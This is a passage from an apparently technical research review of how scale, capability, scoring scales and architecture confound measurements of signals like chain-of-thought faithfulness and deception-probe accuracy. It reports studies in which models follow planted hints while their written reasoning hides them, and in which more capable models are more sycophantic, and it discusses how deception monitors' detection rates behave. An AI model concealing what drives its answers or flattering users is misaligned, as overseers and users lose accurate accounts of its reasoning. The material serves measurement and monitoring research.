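*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later study, used a measure that doesn't rely on comparing answers with and without reasoning. Young tested 12 open reasoning models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. He added hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, he checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases.

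Size explained almost none of this variation, with an $R^2$ of 0.07 between faithfulness and the logarithm of active parameters (those the model uses for each token). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. This is evidence against a simple rule that larger models are less faithful, but not strong evidence that size has no effect. With 12 models, an $R^2$ of 0.07 is compatible with a true correlation of around 0.7. Model families also differed in training, which could hide a trend within each family.

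Accuracy was a better predictor of faithfulness. The $R^2$ between accuracy without hints and faithfulness, calculated from Young's results, is 0.47, with more accurate models being more faithful. The relationship appeared to run the other way in Bentham and colleagues' data. The two studies used different models and questions, but we would expect this reversal if their measures reflect different consequences of capability. A capable model needs its written reasoning less, and it may also be better at noticing and describing a hint.

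Young's baseline also changes between models. He scored faithfulness only where the hint changed the answer, which happened in 20% to 45% of hinted runs depending on the model, so the mix of scored cases can differ between models. The scores and rankings also depend on the judge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated 68.3% of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model's cases as faithful, which put Qwen seventh. A combination of keyword rules and three other language models rated 98.9% as faithful, which put Qwen first.

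### Capability as a hidden variable

Larger models are usually better at almost everything, so any measure that rewards general competence will rise with size. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far this explains scores on safety benchmarks. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on capability benchmarks and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
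2. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and the safety benchmark across models.

Across 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, the first component captured 70.8% of the variance. TruthfulQA, which many researchers use to test truthfulness, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability, compared with an average correlation of 67.5% among the capability benchmarks themselves. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. Resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

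A measure can work well within one model and still mislead across models. One example is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes and is used to measure calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models, compared with 20.1% for a more direct measure of calibration error. A simplified version that scores only whether the chosen answer is correct shows why. A perfectly calibrated model with 60% confidence in every answer has an expected score of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and one with 95% confidence has $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. Lower is better, so the second appears far better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated. On a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, the Brier score can still compare calibration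 methods fairly.

A researcher can try to separate size from capability by comparing models at equal loss. This requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The researcher finds the large model's checkpoint whose loss on held-out text matches the small model's final loss, then runs the same measurement on both. If the signal is equal, the measurement shows no effect of size beyond what the loss reflects. The match is imperfect because the large model has seen less text at that point and hasn't finished training. Losses are also comparable only if both models split text into tokens in the same way.

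Matching on accuracy is often easier. In the addition experiment, a researcher could give the larger model longer sums until both models get the same share right, then compare how often reasoning changes their answers. This holds accuracy constant but changes the questions, so any difference could come from the longer sums. Using only questions that both models answer correctly avoids this problem but leaves out the harder questions.

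Regression uses more models at once. With $N$ now standing for the number of parameters,

$$\text{signal} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 \, \text{capability} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_1$ estimates the effect of size among models of equal capability. The adjustment can be large. If a signal has a correlation of 0.80 with log size and 0.85 with capability, and log size and capability have a correlation of 0.90, then the correlation between the signal and log size falls to 0.15 after controlling for capability.

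That estimate is also very noisy. When two predictors have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 2.3 at a correlation of 0.90 and 3.2 at 0.95. Within one family, size and capability may be almost impossible to separate. Mixing families helps, since a small recent model can be more capable than a large older one. In Ren and colleagues' data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a higher capability score than the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model.

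### When controlling for capability answers another question

Controlling for capability in any of these ways may remove the effect the researcher set out to measure, because size may strengthen a signal by making a model more capable. A larger model might, for example, represent deception more clearly because it understands the situation better. A size coefficient near zero would then show that size has no effect beyond its effect on capability, not that the growth was an artefact.

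Whether to adjust the trend for capability depends on the claim. Someone choosing a monitor for next year's larger model wants to know how the signal changes with everything that size brings, including capability, so the unadjusted trend is the relevant one, provided the other distortions are under control. Someone who claims that scale produces a special internal mechanism, beyond general competence, needs the adjusted comparison. The rise in sycophancy, for example, is closely linked to capability, but it still affects users of the more capable models.

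Adjusting for capability can also introduce bias. If a small model is as capable as a large one, it probably had better data, longer training or a better teacher model. Comparing models of equal capability therefore tends to match well-trained small models with poorly trained large ones. If better training also strengthens the signal directly, it will raise the signal more in the small models, and the estimated effect of size will be too low or even negative.

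## Scoring scales that make gradual change look sharp

Even with the right baseline, a signal can appear to grow faster or slower than it really does, because most scoring scales stretch some parts of their range and compress others. A steady change inside the models may then look like a sudden jump between two sizes, or like no change.

### All-or-nothing scores

The distortion is large when a task counts as a success only if every step is right. If a model gets each of $k$ steps right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^k$. For a task with 20 steps:

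| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |

Between 0.80 and 0.95, success per step rises by less than a fifth, but the task score becomes about 31 times as high.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument to challenge reports of emergent abilities, which are abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably in large models. They assume that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, $N$, grows. The accuracy on an answer of $k$ tokens is then roughly

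$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^k = \exp\left(-k\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of getting one token right, and $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. On a logarithmic size axis, this curve stays near zero and then rises steeply if $k$ is large. The expected number of wrong tokens, $k(1-p)$, falls gradually over the same range.

The apparent threshold also depends on the length of the answer. According to the formula, reaching a given accuracy on a $k$-token answer requires a model $k^{1/a}$ times as large as reaching it on a one-token answer. With $a = 0.5$, a 20-token answer needs a model 400 times as large. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also derives the factor $k^{1/a}$.

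Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument on arithmetic problems with four GPT-3 models. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump with size, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smaller models scored above chance. A short test can easily miss a low but nonzero score. In the 20-step example, a model with a true score of about 0.01 has about a 31% chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks.

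In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent were measured by either exact match with the target text or multiple-choice accuracy. This evidence would be stronger with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores, because commonly used scores would account for many of the jumps even if they didn't cause them. Small image networks provided a more direct demonstration. Their reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but counting only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff made the networks seem to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

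Interpretability scores also often require several criteria to be met at once. Suppose a concept-injection trial counts as a success only if the model's answer meets four independent criteria, such as reporting an injection and naming the right concept. If the chance of meeting each one rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the success rate rises from 0.06 to 0.24.

A single cutoff can make gradual change look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark reports how often a continuous score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose a deception monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score passes a fixed cutoff. The average score on deceptive prompts starts 3 standard deviations below the cutoff and rises by one standard deviation with each larger model. Across five models, the share of deceptive prompts that trigger an alarm would be 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

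### Growth near the ceiling of AUROC

AUROC needs no cutoff, but its scale is uneven too. If a probe's scores for the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table also gives the detection rate when the researcher sets the cutoff to allow false alarms on 1% of negative examples.

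| Separation, $\delta$ | AUROC | Gain in AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 95% |

Each row adds the same separation, but the gain in AUROC shrinks from 0.26 to 0.015. A model family whose scores start near 0.5 will appear to grow much faster than one that starts at 0.92, even if both gain the same separation. Near the ceiling, growth that matters to anyone running a monitor barely changes AUROC. The last step, for example, adds only 0.015 but reduces the share of missed cases from 25% to 5%.

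Kumar's deception probes scored between 0.998 and 1.000 at every size of Gemma 3, which is within this compressed range. Under the normal model, 0.998 corresponds to a separation of about 4.1, while a score that rounds to 1.000 could correspond to any separation above about 4.7. His results therefore can't rule out substantial growth in separation.

Converting AUROC to separation removes the compression but magnifies noise near the top of the scale. A 0.01 rise in AUROC corresponds to 0.04 standard deviations of separation when centred on 0.75, but 0.57 when centred on 0.99. The conversion also depends on assuming normal distributions, which may not hold in the tails. Harder test prompts are a better remedy because they bring every model's AUROC back into the range where it can still change.

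The ceiling also limits extrapolation. Chaudhary and colleagues fitted a power law to the AUROC's distance from 0.5. That distance can't exceed 0.5, but a rising power law has no upper limit, so their fit must fail at some model size, whatever happens to evaluation awareness in larger models.

### Two points on a logarithmic axis

The horizontal axis can also make a trend look sharp. Researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. A quantity that grows in proportion to parameter count then appears to stay flat and rise steeply at the end. On an axis from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, a quantity that is 0.01 at 1 billion, 0.1 at 10 billion and 1 at 100 billion makes about 90% of its rise in the last third.

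Two models are too few to show the shape of a trend. The hypothetical deception probe introduced earlier scored 0.55 at 1 billion parameters and 0.80 at 70 billion. Those scores fit a steady rise on the logarithmic axis, a sudden jump at 5 billion, or a sudden jump at 50 billion. On a model with 8.4 billion parameters, the probe would score about 0.675 if the rise were steady, 0.80 if the jump came at 5 billion, and 0.55 if it came at 50 billion.

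Testing more models helps only if their sizes fall where the score seems to jump. The four GPT-3 models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the last gap was a factor of 26, wider than the range from the first model to the third. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo list sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent emergence, along with the choice of score and small test sets.

### Limits of continuous scores

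Replacing a thresholded score with a continuous one doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced that share to 40%. The Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the relationship, and accuracy weakened it further.

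Whether a model chooses the right answer also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.02 to 0.10 to 0.20 across three models, while that of the only wrong option rises from 0.03 to 0.08 to 0.25. Only the second model chooses the right answer, which a plot of the right answer's probability alone would not show. The log-probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong option is continuous, and its sign shows whether the model chooses the right answer.

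A smooth curve may also track something other than the ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four-option questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly distributed. If it instead gives every option a probability of 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right answer.

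They raise this objection to one of the mirage paper's results, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown. The objection depends on their assumption about how the published scores were normalised, but it shows why a continuous score should be presented with the chance level marked.

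### Jumps that remain

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that some abilities may appear abruptly regardless of the scoring scale, and two later studies report changes that persist under continuous scores.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and plotted test results against training loss instead of size. On eight of 12 datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so the size at which an ability appears depends on how much training each model has had. Outlier features, a few activation dimensions with extreme values, also seem to emerge suddenly when plotted against parameter count but gradually when plotted against perplexity,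 a measure derived from the loss.

For the two exam datasets, the researchers also plotted the probability of the correct option, which stayed flat until about the same loss. This is good evidence of a threshold, but performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below it, so a threshold doesn't have to mean a sudden jump. They didn't repeat this check for mathematics, which they scored by exact match. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their setup, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

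Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked whether a jump could come from chance variation between training runs. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

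The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. That share changed abruptly only at the small end, where highly successful runs first appeared once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger than that.

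With only one training run at each model size, a gradual shift can look like a jump. Suppose successful runs score 0.9, failed runs score 0.1, and the chance of success rises from 30% in a small model to 70% in a large one. The average score rises from 0.34 to 0.66. But one run of each has a 49% chance of showing a jump from 0.1 to 0.9, a 42% chance of showing no change, and a 9% chance of showing a drop from 0.9 to 0.1. Adding test questions therefore can't replace training more runs with different seeds.

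To see whether this happens in language models, Zhao and colleagues took the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, randomised its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text and exam questions. They did this with 80 seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the models split into one cluster near 0% accuracy and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the exam answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its distribution had a single peak ($p < 0.001$). In some other training mixes, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy.

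Thresholded scoring alone is therefore unlikely to create the clusters. The evidence for large models is less direct, since the Qwen runs shared most of their pretrained weights. The models in the low cluster also hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice format, so the split partly reflects whether models had learned the format rather than what they knew.

### Reporting both scores

A study that reports a thresholded score should plot the continuous quantity beside it for the same models and items:

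| Thresholded or compressed score | Continuous quantity to show beside it |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks with every step right | Success rate per step |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Log-probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one |
| Share of prompts above an alarm cutoff | Distribution of probe scores for each class |
| AUROC near 1 | Separation between the classes, in standard deviations |

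Both plots should mark the chance level and any ceiling. The cutoff should stay the same across model sizes unless the researcher holds the false-alarm rate constant instead.

The study should also state which quantity the decision depends on, because a thresholded score is sometimes the right choice. If a dangerous task requires 20 correct steps, the chance of completing all 20 matters more for today's risk than the success rate per step, though the per-step rate gives earlier warning about the next model. An operator choosing a deception monitor needs to know its detection rate at a tolerable number of false alarms. A researcher who claims that larger models represent deception more distinctly needs to measure the separation between the classes, because a jump in the alarm rate isn't enough to support that claim.

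## Differences in architecture and training between sizes

A signal's growth between two models can remain after every correction for chance, sample size, baseline and scale, and still have little to do with their size. Models in one family usually differ in shape, and often in how the developer trained them, and either difference can change a signal. Such growth is real for those two models, so it belongs to $\Delta P$ in the accounting identity. But a researcher who attributes it to size and extends the trend to a larger model is making a mistake.

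Let $f(N, R)$ be the signal in a model with $N$ parameters and design $R$, where the design covers every choice about architecture and training that size doesn't dictate. The difference between a small model (1) and a large one (2) is then

$$f(N_2,R_2) - f(N_1,R_1) = \underbrace{f(N_2,R_1) - f(N_1,R_1)}_{\text{size}} + \underbrace{f(N_2,R_2) - f(N_2,R_1)}_{\text{design}}$$

To separate the two terms, a researcher needs $f(N_2,R_1)$, the signal in a large model with the small model's design, but developers rarely release such a model.

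### What changes within a family

The most visible differences are in attention. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with keys computed from earlier tokens. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head brings in. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. The table gives the shapes of models that researchers often compare. The details for Pythia and Llama come from Carmichael, and those for Qwen come from Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*.

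| Pair | Layers | Query heads per layer | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million and 1 billion | 24 and 16 | 16 and 8 | 64 and 256 dimensions per head; learning rate and batch size |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 24 and 28 | 14 and 12 | 7 and 6 query heads share each set of keys and values |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 and 7 billion | 28 and 28 | 12 and 28 | 2 and 4 sets of keys and values |
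| Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion | 16 and 28 | 32 and 24 | Distillation |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, and Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28 and 32 | 24 and 32 | Separate releases with different training recipes |

Depth doesn't always rise with size. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, while the smaller Pythia-410M has 24. Training can differ too. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions. If only the smaller model in a pair is distilled, the two differ in training method as well as size, because the larger one learned from text alone.

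A less visible difference is whether a model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into predictions. Developers have more reason to share the matrix in small models, where a second one would be a larger fraction of the parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a second matrix would add 51 million parameters at a width of 1,024, an eighth of the total for a 410-million-parameter model. At a width of 5,120 it would add 256 million, about 2% of a 12-billion-parameter model. Sharing ties the directions that represent input tokens to those used for predictions, which could affect a probe on the last layers.

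Models of different sizes trained on the same text see different amounts of data per parameter. With 300 billion tokens, a 70-million-parameter model gets about 4,300 tokens per parameter, while a 12-billion-parameter model gets 25. Post-training can also vary between sizes, and this is especially likely to affect signals that depend on refusals or self-reports.

### Outlier features between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters

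Outlier features, the extreme activation dimensions, once looked like a clear product of scale. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied them in *LLM.int8()* because they interfere with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The simplest 8-bit method scales a set of numbers so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, then rounds each number to an integer, giving 255 possible levels. If the values lie between −3.5 and 3.5, neighbouring levels are about 0.03 apart. A single value of 60 widens the gap to 0.47, leaving only 15 levels for the ordinary values.

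Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The models depended heavily on these dimensions. No model had more than seven, yet setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

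The jump is therefore not a measurement error, but the models on either side of it come from different developers. The 6-billion-parameter model is EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one is Meta's. The next table shows most of the models in the study and places GPT-J slightly below the rounded figures in the paper's main text.

| Model | Perplexity | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value of the most common outlier |
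|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million | 33.5 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| Meta, 125 million | 25.7 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Meta, 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Meta, 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 13.8 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Meta, 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Meta, 13 billion | 12.5 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

Among Meta's models alone, there is still a jump from 52% to 100% of layers, but over a 2.5-fold increase in size rather than 12%. The developer also matters at small sizes. The outliers in Meta's 125-million-parameter model are about three times as large as those in a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size, and larger than those in a GPT-2 model with 12 times as many parameters.

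Dettmers and colleagues concluded that size was one factor among many, along with the amount and quality of training data, because outliers seem to spread gradually as perplexity falls. The number of outlier dimensions never falls as perplexity improves, but it can fall as size increases, from four in Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model to two in the slightly larger GPT-2. The evidence that outliers spread gradually is weaker. Even when plotted against perplexity, the share of layers affected rises from 62% to 100% in a single small step, and the curve is an interpolation between ten models.

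Outliers like these can distort interpretability measurements too. Suppose six of a model's 4,096 activation dimensions always have a value near 40, while the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The six contribute about 9,600 to a vector's squared length, and the rest contribute about 4,090. The activations for two unrelated tokens then have a cosine similarity of about 0.70, whereas without the outliers it would be close to zero. A similarity score could therefore jump between two model sizes because of six dimensions unrelated to the property under study.

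### Training settings that suppress outliers

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether a developer could avoid the problem. They trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same architecture but different settings, converted the weights and activations to 8 bits, and measured the average relative change in performance on eight tasks. The settings were weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training; gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update; dropout, which randomly switches off activations; and the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16, with bf16 covering a wider range of values.

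| Setting | Values tested | Change after 8-bit conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without clipping | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | −1.36%, −0.26%, −0.09% |
| Gradient clipping, with weight decay 0.001 | none, 1 | −1.36%, +0.41% |
| Dropout | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | +0.32%, +0.31%, −0.27%, −0.57% |
| Number format, with weight decay 0.01 | fp16, bf16 | −1.73%, +0.77% |

They then used the most favourable settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping at 1, no dropout, and bf16) to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's average score was 77.31 before conversion and 77.39 after. None of the fully trained models had outlier features as Dettmers and colleagues define them. This is strong evidence that a model can grow well past 6.7 billion parameters without developing them.

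The experiments are less informative about what caused the outliers in Meta's models. No 6-billion-parameter variant met the original definition of an outlier feature, even with the least favourable settings, so Ahmadian and colleagues never reproduced the effect they wanted to explain. When they lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, the fp16 model with a weight decay of 0.01 had six outlier dimensions and the other variants had none, which points to number format and weight decay as causes. But that model lost only 1.73% after conversion, while Meta's OPT-66B, a much larger model tested on fewer tasks, lost about 42%. Something else in Meta's design may have contributed.

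The trend also depends on how researchers define an outlier. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations above each token's mean, Ahmadian and colleagues counted 55 outlier dimensions in their 410-million-parameter model but only 7 in their fully trained 6-billion-parameter model. None of the definitions they tried gave counts that clearly tracked how much quantisation degraded a model's performance.

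He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used a measure that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations:

$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\right)^2}$$

where $s_j$ is the root-mean-square activation in dimension $j$. The result is 1 if all dimensions are equally active and approaches the width $d$ if one dominates. A single dominant dimension therefore scores about 768 in a model of width 768 and about 4,096 in one of width 4,096, so this measure can also rise with size for an uninteresting reason.

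He et al. found that architecture matters as well as training settings. Their alternative layer design removes the normalisation steps that usually rescale activations and makes other changes to keep training stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, it had much lower kurtosis than the standard design and the same perplexity, 13.9. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also helped. In a 125-million-parameter model, the standard design and optimiser gave a perplexity of 16.0, which rose to 63.4 after 8-bit conversion. With the new design and a different optimiser, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. They report reductions in outliers in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

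In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) applied simple 8-bit conversion to OPT 6.7B and to newer models from other developers: three generations of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the 35-billion-parameter Command-R. Outliers damaged the performance of OPT 6.7B only. The newer models still had one or two prominent outlier dimensions, but with less extreme values.

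These comparisons rule out 6.7 billion parameters as a general threshold at which outliers become harmful. They don't rule out growth with size under a fixed recipe, which Meta's older models may well show. They also don't imply that other signals reported to emerge with scale are products of training choices, although each needs the same test.

### A probe score that depends on model shape

Carmichael, whose tokens-per-dimension tests showed how a small sample can hide a signal, found an equally abrupt pattern in a probe score. His work is a single-author preprint. He calculates the score in three steps, to remove what the model's output confidence already reveals:

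1. Predict each token's loss from the model's confidence (the highest probability it gives to any token) and the length of the activation vector. Label the tokens whose loss is higher than predicted.
2. Train a linear probe on the activations to recognise those tokens.
3. On held-out tokens, convert the probe's score $s$, the loss $\ell$, the confidence and the vector length to ranks. Calculate the parts of $s$ and $\ell$ that confidence and vector length predict, $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{\ell}$, and correlate what remains:

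$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \text{corr}\left(s - \hat{s},\; \ell - \hat{\ell}\right)$$

For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514 before this control and 0.289 after it. Across 14 models, the control removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. That range is wide enough to create or hide a trend. If two models both had a raw correlation of 0.50, removing the smallest and largest of these shares would leave them at 0.28 and 0.12.

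Carmichael then compared the models in Pythia, a suite whose developers used the same text, tokenizer and type of optimiser at every size.

| Parameters | Layers | Heads | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| **410 million** | **24** | **16** | **1,024** | **0.105** |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| **1.4 billion** | **24** | **16** | **2,048** | **0.106** |
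| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

Both models with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, and the others scored between 0.21 and 0.38. A second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a version of the text without duplicates, scored 0.100. Neither probing at any layer nor using a nonlinear probe raised the low scores into the range of the others.

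A study comparing two sizes from this suite could report a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which two it used. The score more than doubles from 410 million to 1 billion parameters, falls by more than half from 1 billion to 1.4 billion, and doesn't change from 410 million to 1.4 billion. Of the 28 possible pairs, the larger model scores higher in 11 and lower in 17.

It is less certain that the shape itself causes the low scores. Carmichael notes that the two models with 24 layers and 16 heads have the lowest scores, and that a randomly chosen pair would produce so large a gap only 1 time in 28 ($p = 0.036$). But the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also share a shape, so either pair could have stood out, which doubles the probability to about 7%. The model trained on deduplicated text makes luck less likely, but most of its design is the same, so it is not fully independent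 evidence. No other model in the suite has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effects of depth and head count.

Other model families show that shape alone does not explain the score. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but Mistral scores 0.313 and Llama 0.093. In Llama, the score falls from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion, while in Qwen 2.5 it stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion. The Llama drop could come from shape, distillation or size. A researcher who studied only Llama might conclude that larger models are harder to monitor, although Qwen 2.5 shows no such trend.

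### Circuits and attention type

Architecture may also affect circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with three Qwen 2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He disabled attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on each task. The tasks were identifying which of two people in a sentence receives an object, continuing a repeated pattern, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

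| Model | Recipient's name | Repeated pattern | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than size does. The difference between the families is large and fairly consistent, but he acknowledges that they also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe. He also used a different prompt format for each family in the factual-recall task.

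The two models' circuits are also counted in different units. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model affects six query heads at once. The model has 56 such sets, while the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model has 384 separate heads. If each step disabled a different set, the repeated-pattern circuit takes up 11% of Qwen's sets but only 6% of Pythia's heads. For the recipient's name, the shares are 1.8% and 0.5%. By this measure, Qwen's circuits are less concentrated than Pythia's on both tasks. Only factual recall still supports the original conclusion, with a share of 1.8% in Qwen and 13% in Pythia.

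The trends with size are fragile too. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew, rather than on the 84 facts that all three knew, the number of heads fell from 135 to 36 to 4. This would make factual recall appear far more concentrated in larger models, but those models were answering a different set of questions. He also reports an abrupt change in Qwen between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the paper lists one disabled head for the smallest model in a table and eight in the text. Disabling all the attention heads in the first layer provides better evidence of a change. It lowers accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest.

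### Controlling for design

Training a suite of models on one recipe rules out many alternative explanations. All Pythia models use the same training text and tokenizer, so neither can explain differences between sizes. But learning rate, batch size and model shape vary across the suite, so it is only a partial control.

Pythia contains two pairs of models that have the same numbers of layers and heads but different widths. Carmichael's score changes by 0.001 between the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and rises by 0.032 between those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters have the same width but different numbers of layers and heads, and their scores differ by 0.140. In this suite, then, making a model wider had little effect on the score compared with changing its numbers of layers and heads.

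A researcher can also use intermediate checkpoints to follow a signal through training, as Carmichael did for the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models. After about 0.5 billion tokens, they scored 0.315 and 0.297. Both fell below 0.15 partway through training, but the smaller model recovered, while the larger one recovered only temporarily. The larger model's early score shows that its 24-layer, 16-head shape doesn't prevent the signal from forming. The timing of the comparison also matters, because the two models score similarly early in training and very differently at the end.

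The 1.4-billion-parameter model had both the lower perplexity, 18.4 against 20.6, and the lower probe score, so matching the final models on capability would not have removed the difference. An intermediate checkpoint is still an imperfect substitute for a finished model, partly because developers usually reduce the learning rate during training.

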